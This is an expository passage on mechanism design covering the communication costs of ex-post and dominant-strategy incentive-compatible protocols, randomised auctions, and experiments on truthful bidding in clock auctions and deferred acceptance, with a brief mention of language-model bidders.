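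Secure multi-party computation takes this power away from them. It is a family of cryptographic methods that let participants jointly compute a result without showing each other their inputs. Haupt and Hitzig note that cryptographic tools can keep all private information from the designer, assuming certain calculations are infeasible. Danish sugar beet farmers took part in one of the first large-scale uses, a double auction, although its designers later wondered whether they had needed the method's full power.

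If every participant must fix their input before learning anything and the computation always finishes, they face the same choice as people reporting to an honest centre, so truthfulness is dominant under a strategy-proof rule. If someone can stop the computation after learning part of the result, they can again make their behaviour depend on the others' reports, much like a bidder who refuses to open a bid. Participants must also believe that the method works. Haupt and Hitzig cite a survey in which only 61% of WhatsApp users believed the company's statement that their messages were end-to-end encrypted.

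## How much communication dominance costs

Collecting complete reports in a single round keeps truth-telling a dominant strategy under a strategy-proof rule, but the reports can be extremely long. To find out how much of this length is unavoidable, computer scientists compare the shortest protocol that finds the outcome with the shortest that is also EPIC and the shortest that is also DSIC.

### Three measures

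For a rule $f$, let $CC(f)$ be the communication cost of the cheapest deterministic protocol that finds the outcome when everyone follows instructions. Let $CC^{\mathrm{EPIC}}(f)$ and $CC^{\mathrm{DSIC}}(f)$ be the costs of the cheapest EPIC and DSIC protocols for $f$. These protocols also have to find payments, and the designer may choose any payments that make the rule strategy-proof. Every DSIC protocol is EPIC, and every EPIC protocol finds the outcome, so

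$$CC(f) \;\le\; CC^{\mathrm{EPIC}}(f) \;\le\; CC^{\mathrm{DSIC}}(f).$$

Neither gap can be more than exponential, because a designer can turn any protocol into a single round. Suppose participants send one bit at a time and at most $c$ bits in all. The game tree then has fewer than $2^c$ points where someone sends a bit. All participants can simultaneously report the bit they would send at each of their own points, and the designer can follow the resulting path through the tree. A 10-bit protocol becomes a single round of at most 1,023 bits.

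In one round, the designer can base the payments on the same messages by choosing one type to represent each message, as Fadel and Segal do. The flattened protocol is then EPIC, and it is also DSIC once the designer removes unused messages. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that all three costs are therefore within an exponential of each other.

Fadel and Segal were the first to ask how far apart $CC$ and $CC^{\mathrm{EPIC}}$ can be, and showed that they can differ. In 2013, Moshe Babaioff, Liad Blumrosen and Michael Schapira found rules for which the gap grows in proportion to the number of participants. Rubinstein and colleagues then proved that both gaps can be exponential with only two participants. Shahar Dobzinski and Shiri Ron independently found a similar example for the first gap.

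### Payments that take longer to state than the outcome

In the example for the first gap, the outcomes are numbered from 1 to $n+1$. Bob is indifferent among them, and his type is a string of $n$ bits, $b_1, \dots, b_n$. Alice's type consists of a position $i$ between 1 and $n$ and one of four variants. She cares only about outcomes $i$ and $i+1$ and would not accept any other at any price. With $\varepsilon = 2^{-n}$, a tiny amount, her values and the rule are as follows:

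| Alice's variant | Value of $i$ | Value of $i+1$ | Outcome if $b_i = 0$ | Outcome if $b_i = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low 1 | $\varepsilon$ | 0 | $i$ | $i$ |
| Low 2 | 0 | $\varepsilon$ | $i+1$ | $i$ |
| High 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $2^i$ | $i+1$ | $i$ |
| High 2 | 0 | $2^i + \varepsilon$ | $i+1$ | $i+1$ |

Alice and Bob can find the outcome with little communication. She states her type, and he replies with the bit $b_i$. If $n$ is 1,000, she has 4,000 possible types, so the exchange takes 13 bits.

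The payments need far more. By the taxation principle, Bob's string fixes one price for each outcome. If $b_i$ is 0, the two low variants get different outcomes although they value them almost equally, so both are content only if $i$ and $i+1$ cost almost the same. If $b_i$ is 1, the two high variants get different outcomes although both value $i+1$ about $2^i$ more, so $i+1$ must cost about $2^i$ more. Adding these differences gives

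$$\text{price of } (n+1) - \text{price of } 1 \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i 2^i .$$

If Bob's string is 101, for example, the last outcome costs about 2 + 8 = 10 more than the first. Each string gives a different total, so anyone who knows the two prices can work out the whole string.

One type of Alice always gets outcome 1, and another always gets outcome $n+1$. If each ran the protocol with the same Bob, the messages from the two runs would together determine all $n$ bits of his string. So in the worst case, at least one of the runs takes at least $n/2$ bits, which is 500 when $n$ is 1,000. There is an EPIC protocol that uses about 1,000 bits, since Bob can add the price to his reply.

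The example relies on prices with very many digits. Any example with two participants must do so, because each participant can state at the end what the other owes, which takes no more bits than writing the payments down. The rule itself can be an ordinary one. Rubinstein and colleagues give Bob values under which it maximises total value, and the prices are then VCG payments.

If a rule maximises total value and every value can be written in a few bits, finding payments takes little extra communication. After the outcome is chosen, each participant can state their value for it and receive the sum of the others' values, which is a VCG payment with $h_i = 0$. For other rules, Dobzinski and Ron found that computing the outcome with payments can take exponentially more communication than computing the outcome alone, even with three bidders and no long numbers.

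Fadel and Segal also asked whether limiting the precision of people's values would reduce the extra communication that incentives require under the weaker Bayesian standard. Rubinstein and Zhao show that it doesn't always. They consider a seller with $n$ items and a buyer who wants only one of them and whose values have a fixed number of digits. An obedient buyer can carry out the sale that maximises expected revenue with about $\log n$ bits. Any protocol that gives the buyer a reason to be honest needs at least on the order of $n$ bits, even if it secures only a fixed fraction of that revenue.

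### Why a short protocol must allow a damaging reply

The second gap appears when Alice and Bob divide two lots of items. With 20 items in each lot, the EPIC protocol uses 36 bits, but Bob can reward Alice for lying about one lot by giving her the better half of the other. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that every short protocol for this rule has the same flaw.

Let $K$ be the number of ways to split a lot into halves, which is 92,378 for a lot of 20 items. Alice's type includes a pair of splits, one for each lot, and Bob's type is two lists of $K$ answers, which specify the half he wants in each split. Call a pair of splits open if all four combinations of Bob's answers to it are still consistent with his messages so far.

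Suppose Alice is about to speak, her pair is open, and another of her types, which shares one of her two splits, would send a different message. Bob can then use the lot where the splits agree to reward her for imitating that type. In a DSIC protocol, the two types must therefore send the same message.

This requirement extends to all open pairs. Suppose Alice's types (3, 8) and (5, 9) both have open pairs. Both must send the same message as (3, 9), because (3, 8) has the same first split and (5, 9) has the same second split. All of Alice's types with open pairs therefore send the same message every time she speaks. But the protocol must identify her pair by the end, because the items must be divided along exactly those splits. It can do so only if Bob's messages have closed enough pairs.

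In a short protocol, Bob cannot close enough pairs. Rubinstein and colleagues sort the $K^2$ pairs into $K$ groups, so that each group uses every answer on Bob's two lists exactly once. To close a pair, Bob has to rule out at least one of its four combinations of answers. Since pairs in the same group share no answers, each closed pair leaves at most three quarters of the types he could otherwise have. A protocol of $C$ bits cannot narrow down his type very far, so for most of his types it closes at most $10C$ pairs in any group.

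So if $C$ is less than $K/10$, some pairs stay open until the protocol ends. Suppose Bob has one of these typical types, and Alice keeps sending the message that her open types share. The protocol then ends without separating those types, and it gets the division wrong for some of them.

With 20 items per lot, a DSIC protocol therefore needs more than 9,200 bits if the participants speak in turn and see every message. Hiding messages can reduce this by at most half, because the only efficient way to get the right answers from Bob is to let him learn a lot about Alice's splits. Rubinstein and colleagues add more types of Alice to extend the exponential bound to protocols with payments.

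The damaging reply may not be available the first time Alice speaks. Suppose each lot has four items, and Bob begins by saying which half he wants of AB|CD and which of EF|GH. The designer then asks Alice whether these are her two splits. Her answer discloses something, but she cannot regret being honest:

- If both splits are hers, Bob has already settled what she gets.
- If only one is hers, she can still collect the half he has left her in that lot, and by saying no she keeps her chances in the other.
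- If neither is hers, a false yes gets her nothing of value.

Some protocols have a branch with no damaging reply. Suppose the first question is whether Bob's entire list for the first lot is one particular list. If he says yes, the designer can keep honesty dominant, as before, by leaving Alice's split of the first lot until the end. Hardly any of Bob's types reach this branch, so the proof follows a typical type.

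### Identical items

Dobzinski and colleagues show that the second gap also arises in ordinary auctions. Suppose an auctioneer wants to maximise total value when selling $m$ identical items to two bidders, each of whom values an additional item no more than the one before.

An EPIC auction needs only a few questions. With 1,000 items, the auctioneer can start from an even split and ask Alice how much she values a 501st item and Bob how much he values his 500th. If Alice's value is higher, she should get more than 500 items, and otherwise she need not. Each step halves the range of possible divisions, so about ten steps are enough. Both bidders then state their values for their own share and for all 1,000 items, which determines the VCG payments. The total number of bits is polynomial in $\log m$.

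A DSIC auction that everyone can observe needs at least on the order of $m \log m$ bits. An example with two licences shows why. Alice values her first licence at 10 and a second at either 2 or 4, and Bob values his first at 10 and a second at either 0 or 1. They should always get one licence each. Under VCG payments, each pays what a second licence is worth to the other.

Suppose Bob speaks first, and a second licence is worth 0 to him. If Alice plans to say 4 after he says 0 and 2 after he says 1, he gets the same licence either way but pays 4 if he is honest and 2 if he lies. If Alice speaks first instead, Bob can likewise make honesty worse for her by planning to say 1 after her honest value and 0 after a false one. Honesty is therefore dominant for both only if neither hears the other's number before committing to their own.

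With so few types, the auctioneer could avoid the problem by charging a fixed price. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that the auctioneer cannot do this when bidders may have any decreasing values and pay nothing if they win nothing, because the prices must then be close to VCG payments.

If Alice gets $s$ of the $m$ items, Bob's payment depends on her value for $s$ items. The proof uses a large family of types for which almost any division could still be best after the first round, so one bidder's first message must determine that bidder's value for every number of items. The family has $2(m+1)^{m-2}$ members, so for 1,000 items the message takes almost 10,000 bits.

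Dobzinski and colleagues prove a similar result for non-identical items when bidders have gross substitutes valuations, meaning that raising the prices of some items never makes a bidder give up an item whose price hasn't changed. Additive and unit-demand valuations are special cases. An EPIC auction can find the best allocation with a number of bits polynomial in $m$, but a DSIC auction needs exponentially many, even with two bidders.

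### Accepting slightly less than the maximum

For identical items, nearly all of this extra communication comes from requiring the exact maximum. Dobzinski and colleagues describe a DSIC auction that guarantees at least a $1 - \varepsilon$ share of that maximum with few messages. The auctioneer packs the items into equal blocks of about $\varepsilon m / n^2$ items, where $n$ is the number of bidders. In a single round, all bidders state their value for every possible number of blocks. The auctioneer then chooses the best allocation of whole blocks and charges VCG payments.

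With two bidders, a million items and $\varepsilon$ = 1%, a block has 2,500 items. Each bidder sends 400 numbers instead of a million, and the auction achieves at least 99% of the maximum.

The argument starts from the best allocation of single items, in which some bidder gets at least $m/n$ of them. We can round every other bidder's share up to whole blocks by taking the extra items from this bidder. The others lose nothing, and this bidder gives up at most $\varepsilon m/n$ items, which is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their share. Since each additional item is worth no more than the one before, this bidder loses at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their value.

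### From two bidders to three

Dobzinski proved in 2016 that a designer can turn any EPIC auction for two bidders into a DSIC one with only a polynomial increase in communication, provided that bidders may have a wide enough range of valuations. The range is wide enough if it includes all XOS valuations, which assign each bundle the highest of several additive estimates.

The proof uses the menu of bundles and prices that Alice faces, which depends only on Bob's type when there are two bidders. If valuations can vary widely, a short EPIC auction cannot have very many different menus, so Bob can name one in a fairly short message and commit to it before he hears from Alice. In the division of two lots with 20 items each, each of Bob's types gives Alice a different menu, and he would need 184,756 bits to name it.

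The theorem does not apply to valuations as restricted as gross substitutes, so it is consistent with the exponential gap for two bidders with those valuations. When bidders can have any XOS valuation, even an EPIC auction needs exponential communication to find the exact maximum, so there is no short EPIC auction to compare with a longer dominant-strategy one.

With three bidders, Alice's menu depends jointly on Bob's and Carol's types, so neither of them can state it alone. Dobzinski and colleagues construct a rule for three bidders with general valuations that has an EPIC protocol of $c$ bits, but every DSIC protocol for it needs exponentially many bits in $c$.

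### How much value a short DSIC auction can guarantee

With many bidders and many different items, exact maximisation is impractical under general valuations, even if every bidder follows the protocol. Designers therefore look for an approximation factor $r$, meaning that the auction always achieves at least $1/r$ of the maximum. If we ignore incentives, protocols with polynomial communication can achieve a factor of about $\sqrt m$ but no better.

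Dobzinski and colleagues showed that dominance makes this much worse. No deterministic DSIC auction with polynomial communication has a factor below $m^{1-\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above 0. Qiu tightened this bound in October 2026, showing that the best factor with $2^\gamma$ bits is $m/\gamma$ up to a constant, for $\gamma$ between $\log m$ and $m$. A 2024 auction by Qiu and Matthew Weinberg achieves this factor. Halving the factor requires doubling $\gamma$, which squares the number of bits.

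Both lower bounds assume that the auctioneer never pays bidders and that honest bidders never lose money. Both proofs turn a good DSIC auction into a good one-round procedure and then show that no such procedure can be short.

The first step examines the first round in which any bidder discloses anything. A splicing argument shows that almost every other bidder must disclose something in the same round. In Qiu's version, each of these bidders' messages must change when their value for a special item or bundle passes some threshold.

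Suppose Alice sends X when this value is 40 and Y when it is 41, and that at 41 she earns 30 by sending Y and continuing honestly. At 40 she could act as if the value were 41 and earn at least 29. If the others could leave her with only 5 after X, they could do so while still behaving normally after Y, and she would regret sending X. So once the first messages are in, X must guarantee her at least 29, whatever the others do later. A referee who sees only the first round can therefore work out which bidders have such guarantees and allocate the items accordingly.

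The second step uses groups of bidders. Each group has an exponentially long list of sets, and each set is valued highly by exactly one member. One set per group is compatible with the corresponding sets of the other groups, while the rest conflict with one another. Nearly all the value comes from giving each group's compatible set to the right member, but the members do not know which set it is. The referee could use a second round to ask who wants that set, but in a single round the members have to describe their whole lists.

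Qiu uses the same proof for narrower classes of valuations:

| Valuations | Best known factor without incentives | Deterministic DSIC with $2^\gamma$ bits: lower bound on the factor | Randomised DSIC: known factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | $\sqrt m$ | $m/\gamma$ | $\sqrt m$ |
| XOS | Constant | $(m/\gamma)^{1/5}$ | $(\log\log m)^2$ |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | $(m/\gamma)^{1/7}$ | $(\log\log m)^2$ |

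The entries leave out constants, and the first and last columns are for polynomial communication. The bound for gross substitutes resolves a question that Dobzinski and colleagues left open. For these valuations, a short EPIC auction achieves the maximum, but no short deterministic DSIC auction guarantees any fixed share of it as the number of items grows. But the bound rises slowly. If its constant were 1, $m/\gamma$ would have to reach ten million before the bound ruled out a factor below 10.

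The true factors for XOS and gross substitutes may be much higher than these bounds. The DSIC auction that Dobzinski and colleagues cite for these classes has a factor of about $\sqrt m$. The proof method cannot close this gap, because it never gives a stronger bound for DSIC auctions than for one-round procedures, and a one-round procedure achieves a factor of about $m^{1/3}$.

### What randomisation changes

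A randomised auction is universally DSIC if it chooses at random among deterministic auctions that are each DSIC, so honesty is dominant even for bidders who know which one was chosen. For general valuations, such an auction can achieve an approximation factor of about $\sqrt m$ with polynomial communication, which is as good as any polynomial-communication protocol that ignores incentives. Randomisation therefore removes nearly all the loss that requiring dominant-strategy truthfulness causes in deterministic auctions for these valuations.

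Qiu shows that even a universally DSIC auction needs exponential communication to guarantee 99.99% of the maximum for two bidders with weighted matroid rank valuations, a subclass of gross substitutes. An EPIC auction reaches 100% with short messages. Under these valuations, each bidder puts a fixed weight on every item but can use only certain combinations, and a bundle is worth the total weight of the best usable combination in it. According to Qiu, the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro largely generated this proof after he gave it a corresponding result for one-round procedures, where guaranteeing any fixed share above 15/16 takes exponential communication even if all the weights are equal.

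Qiu also gives a universally DSIC auction that guarantees about 61.8% of the maximum for two bidders with submodular valuations, under which an item adds less value the more items a bidder already has. Selling everything as one bundle guarantees half, and no earlier auction with polynomial communication guaranteed more, even among randomised auctions that only had to be EPIC.

The mechanism first gives away some of the items at random. For each remaining item, both bidders state a value, and the higher bidder may buy the item at the value the other stated. Each bidder then buys the set they like best at these prices. The sale works well when the value of a bundle is close to the sum of its items' values. When it is far from that sum, bidders may leave many items unsold, but a random allocation then achieves more than half of the optimal welfare.

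Randomisation can reduce communication further if the designer counts bits on average instead of in the worst case. Rubinstein and Zhao discuss the sale of two items to one buyer, whose values for them are independent draws from the same simple distribution. The sale that maximises expected revenue has infinitely many options, so a buyer who had to name one exactly would need infinitely many bits. Their randomised protocol gives the same expected allocation and payment with fewer than two bits from the buyer on average. Honesty is optimal for the buyer on average over the protocol's random draws, which is a weaker guarantee than universal DSIC.

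### Open questions

For general valuations, nobody knows whether requiring only EPIC instead of DSIC allows a better approximation. The best known deterministic EPIC auction with polynomial communication achieves a factor of about $m/\log m$, and it is the same DSIC auction that matches Qiu's bound. The only known lower bound for EPIC auctions is the one that applies even without incentive constraints, so better EPIC auctions may exist.

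Lower bounds specific to EPIC are rare. Ron and colleagues prove one for three bidders, where one bidder may want only a particular bundle and the other two may have subadditive valuations, under which a bundle is never worth more than its parts separately. Suppose the other two could get a total value of $c$ from all the items. The auctioneer offers the first bidder their bundle at a price $p$, without knowing how much the other two could get from what is left. Two things can go wrong:

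- The first bidder's value is just above $p$, so they buy, and the remaining items turn out to be worth almost nothing. The total is about $p$, when it could have been $c$.
- The first bidder's value is just below $p$, so they decline, although the other two could have reached $c$ without that bundle. Short messages may secure only $c/2$ for those two, while the maximum is about $c + p$.

The best price $p$ is about $0.366c$, where $p/c$ equals $(c/2)/(c+p)$. Ron and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that no deterministic EPIC auction with polynomial communication guarantees more than 36.6% of the maximum, while a protocol that ignores incentives guarantees 50%.

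Some basic cases are unsettled even with two bidders. Qiu leaves open whether a deterministic DSIC auction with polynomial communication can guarantee more than half of the maximum for weighted matroid rank valuations. The same question is open for deterministic EPIC auctions with submodular valuations, and for XOS valuations it is open even for randomised auctions.

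## How people behave when the same rule is run in one round or several

A DSIC protocol makes honesty a participant's best strategy, but laboratory experiments show that many people do not recognise this, and that the protocol affects how many do. In some experiments, honesty is dominant whether participants act in one round or step by step. In others, it is dominant only in the one-round version, so these experiments can show whether people become less honest when the formal guarantee is weaker.

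### Sealed bids, clocks and turns

John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported in 1987 that bidders are much more likely to play their dominant strategy in an ascending clock auction than in a sealed-bid second-price auction. They suggested that sealed bidders fail to see that bidding slightly above their value helps them win only when the price is more than the item is worth to them. Li counts only two groups of bidders in each format, and because each group played many auctions together, those auctions are not independent observations.

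Li repeated the comparison in 2015 with 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten sealed-bid auctions and the other half played ten clock auctions, for a prize worth between \$10 and \$130 to each bidder. Each group then played ten more auctions in the same format, with a random mark-up of up to \$3 added to the price. Hardly anyone could have seen the versions with a mark-up before, so familiarity with clock auctions could not explain a difference between the two formats in those rounds.

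In the last part, newly formed groups of four divided four money prizes by serial dictatorship. In one version all members ranked the prizes at the same time, and in the other they took turns picking. An honest ranking listed the amounts from largest to smallest.

| Rule and rounds | Measure of error | One round | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, rounds 1–5 | Average error in the price | \$8.04 | \$3.19 |
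| Second-price auction, rounds 6–10 | Average error in the price | \$4.99 | \$1.77 |
| With mark-up, rounds 1–5 | Average error in the price | \$3.99 | \$1.83 |
| With mark-up, rounds 6–10 | Average error in the price | \$3.69 | \$1.29 |
| Serial dictatorship, rounds 1–5 | Games with a wrong outcome | 43% | 8% |
| Serial dictatorship, rounds 6–10 | Games with a wrong outcome | 29% | 7% |

The price error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. If everyone had bid honestly, the winner would have earned about \$4 on average, so the typical error in the sealed-bid auction was larger than that profit. In the one-round serial dictatorship, 29% of the submitted lists put the amounts in the wrong order, most often by swapping the two largest.

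Honesty was not dominant over the ten auctions as a whole. The groups stayed together and saw all the bids after each auction, so a bidder could have rewarded or punished earlier bids, as Bob did when the seller published the bids between two auctions. Li assumes that participants treated each auction separately. A later experiment on serial dictatorship avoided this problem by having 404 other students play only once, for prizes of up to \$15. The outcome was wrong in 40% of the one-round games and 8% of those in which participants took turns.

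Li attributes the difference to the difficulty of reasoning case by case, which bidders must do in a sealed-bid auction but not in a clock auction. An earlier version of Li's paper cites a similar result from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a 1992 study by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, 63% of participants defected when they did not know the other player's choice, compared with 84% when they knew the other had cooperated and 97% when they knew the other had defected.

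Telling the second player the first player's move makes the second player's choice easier, but it can leave the first without a dominant strategy. If the second player copies the first, the first does better by cooperating. Li's sequential games avoid this conflict because they are obviously strategy-proof, so players can more easily see that honesty is their best strategy, and it remains best however others respond.

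### What it is about the clock

In a clock auction, unlike a sealed-bid auction, bidders see the price rise, decide during the auction, and usually see how many rivals remain. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, summarise an experiment that separates these features. They reran Li's two auctions with students in Berlin and added three intermediate formats, with 340 participants in all.

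In two of the new formats, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock carry them out. They could not act while the clock ran, so the game was still a sealed-bid auction. Only one of these two formats showed how many bidders were left. In the third new format, bidders acted live on the clock but could not see rivals leave.

After the first three rounds, errors in the full clock auction were well below those in the plain sealed-bid auction. The passive clock alone accounted for about half of this reduction. Letting bidders act live accounted for another 12%, which was not statistically significant, and showing them live how many rivals remained accounted for almost 40%. Yet of these changes, only acting live makes the auction obviously strategy-proof. As Zhang points out, a standard that compares worst and best results cannot explain the effect of the passive clock, because the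 clock does not change the game tree.

Obviousness helped more in the first round. Bidders in all formats at first bid too little, but their average error was 12 to 15 euros with sealed bids and 6 to 10 euros on a live clock. In the plain sealed-bid auction, bidders then learned to bid too much, and eventually about 40% of bids exceeded the bidder's value by more than a euro, while this share stayed below 20% in every other format. The live clock therefore gave bidders who could not see rivals leave a head start of about one round, and a passive clock let sealed bidders catch up.

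Researchers disagree about how the passive clock helps. Feffer and Tokarski (2026), in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, suggest that it makes bidders notice the analogy with a live clock, which they find easier to understand. But the instructions already described the clock, and it made little difference in the first round, before anyone had watched it run. This better fits the view of Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, who conclude that people do not look for a dominant strategy and have to discover it through feedback.

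The earlier evidence also fits obvious strategy-proofness less well than it first appears to. In Li's clock auction, nobody wins if the last bidders leave at the same moment. *Generalizing Obvious Dominance using the Sure-thing Principle* (Chew and Wang, 2022) notes that Kagel and his co-authors used the more common rule, which picks one of these bidders at random. Suppose Alice values the prize at 10 and the price is 5. If she leaves now, everyone else may leave too and she may win the draw, for a profit of 5. If she stays, she may be outbid and earn nothing. Staying is still dominant, but it is not obviously dominant, so the 1987 result cannot be due to obvious dominance in Li's sense.

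Language models show a similar difference between formats. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' bids in several auctions with human results reconstructed from published experiments. The human bids were off by 9.3% of the average honest bid in the sealed-bid second-price auction, 5.8% in a clock auction that hid rivals' exits and 3.5% in one that showed them. Clock auctions also reduced errors for every model that produced enough usable bids in them. Describing the sealed-bid auction as a clock helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already bidding close to its value. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, bid almost exactly its value in the sealed-bid auction but produced no usable clock bids. People mostly bid too much, while most of the models that made errors bid too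 little, so the models are better evidence of which format is harder than of the mistakes people make in it.

### Deferred acceptance, one application at a time

Truthfulness remains a dominant strategy in the step-by-step versions of these auctions and serial dictatorships. Deferred acceptance is a better test of the formal standard because its step-by-step version is EPIC but not DSIC. Students in that version apply live to one school at a time, and honest students always apply to their favourite school that has not yet rejected them.

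An example shows why this is not dominant. Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one place each, and Alice likes X best and Z least. X gives priority to Carol, then Alice, then Bob, while Y gives it to Bob, then Carol, then Alice. Carol applies to Y first, then to X if Y rejects her. Bob applies to X first. If X rejects him in the first step, he applies to Y next, but if it rejects him later, he applies to Z.

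- If Alice honestly starts with X, she displaces Bob at once. He then displaces Carol at Y, and she displaces Alice at X. Y also turns Alice down, so she ends up at Z.
- If Alice starts with Y, it rejects her in favour of Carol, and she reaches X one step later. Bob now goes to Z, and Alice keeps her place at X.

Bob combines parts of two rankings here. He never sees Alice's applications, but he can tell which ranking to follow from when he is rejected. From the theory alone, then, we would expect people to be at least as truthful when they submit a full ranking in one round.

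Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz (2019), in *Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice*, compared the one-round and multi-round versions with 96 students at the University of Valencia, half in each. (Another 96 took part in versions where schools make the offers.) Groups of four competed for four school places and knew everyone's preferences and priorities. Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, ran larger markets in Berlin, with 288 students in groups of eight competing for eight university places over 20 rounds. Their participants knew everyone's preferences but only their own exam grades, which determined their priority. In a third version, each university also published the lowest grade it was currently accepting.

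| Market and version | Truthful play | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Four students, one round | 47% | 64% |
| Four students, step by step | 55% | 77% |
| Eight students, one round | 48% | 37% |
| Eight students, step by step | 64% | 60% |
| Eight students, step by step with published grades | 70% | 65% |

An outcome is stable if no student prefers an empty place, or one held by someone with lower priority, to their own. Truthfulness and stability were both higher in the step-by-step versions, although truth-telling was a dominant strategy only in the one-round version.

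The evidence on truthfulness from the smaller markets is weak. A full ranking shows every mistake, whereas a student whose first application succeeds never shows what they would have done next. If a ranking counts as truthful when it is correct down to the school the student would get if everyone were honest, Klijn and colleagues' figure for one round rises to about 58%, slightly above the step-by-step figure. When all four students had the same preferences, 52% were truthful in one round and 43% step by step. Bó and Hakimov's result holds after the same adjustment, and they suggest that larger markets leave more room for improvement because long rankings produce more mistakes.

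Acting step by step helped most with the choices at the top of the ranking, which suggests that difficulty in thinking through the lower places was not the main problem. Students typically erred by skipping a popular university, or one where their grade was relatively low, to avoid a rejection. In the step-by-step version, students who skipped a university and were turned down by the next one learned at once that their plan had failed. Bó and Hakimov argue that this feedback leads people to give up skipping sooner. Their explanation also implies that clock bidders should do worse when they cannot see rivals leave, as they did in Berlin.

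Another explanation is that people try to avoid disappointment. In *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility*, Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues assume that people care about good and bad news relative to what they expected, so a student may avoid a desirable school to avoid being let down. Their model predicts large differences in behaviour between the versions of deferred acceptance they studied, whereas standard theory predicts honesty in all of them. They report that two experiments with 500 participants support the model.

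Publishing the lowest accepted grades raised truthful play from 74% to 82% in the last ten rounds, even though it gives participants more to react to, and so more ways to make honesty worse for someone else. After a first rejection, students could see which universities were still within reach, and almost all applied to the best of these. Bó and Hakimov point to a similar pattern in Kagel and Levin's experiments with Ausubel's auction, where bidders were honest more often than in the sealed-bid version, even though visible bids mean that honesty is not a dominant strategy.

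DSIC and EPIC rank protocols by the behaviour they withstand. These experiments hardly tested that, because participants earned money only from their own place, did not know whose application had displaced them, and had little reason to follow a plan like Bob's. With that danger largely absent, the results depended more on how easily people could see that honesty was best. A designer who expects collusion or spite cannot infer from them that the step-by-step version is safer.

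The results also do not show exactly how many people made mistakes. In one round, departing from an honest ranking is a mistake or at best harmless, but in the step-by-step version it might be a good response to what others would do later. Bó and Hakimov explain that they cannot check this because they saw only participants' actual replies, not their complete strategies.

### Stakes, students and experience

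The prizes in Li's repeated serial dictatorship were at most \$1.25 a round, so participants may not have thought hard. Low stakes cannot fully explain the mistakes, because mistakes in the one-round version were about as common when the prizes were twelve times as large. In that experiment, students who submitted a wrong list lost \$2.30 on average. In Bó and Hakimov's one-round version, untruthful participants lost about €2.37, and a first-choice place was worth €22.

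People also misreport outside the laboratory. Klijn and colleagues cite studies that found untruthful rankings under deferred acceptance among applicants for medical residencies in the United States and for graduate programmes in psychology in Israel. These studies confirm that one-round reporting is difficult even when careers are at stake, but they do not show whether the applicants would have been more truthful if they had reported their preferences step by step.

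Nearly all participants in these experiments were university students. Professional bidders may need less help from the protocol, and Li considers obvious strategy-proofness too demanding when participants are expert strategists and a trusted third party audits the mechanism. Families choosing a school may need more help, and many face the choice only once or twice.

Experience also narrows the gap. In the Berlin auctions, errors fell in every format, and in the last four of the 20 rounds no format differed significantly from the full clock, although the difference for the plain sealed-bid auction was close to significant (p = 0.064). An advertiser who bids every day may therefore learn to bid truthfully under either protocol. Someone who takes part only once cannot learn this way unless the designer lets them practise first.
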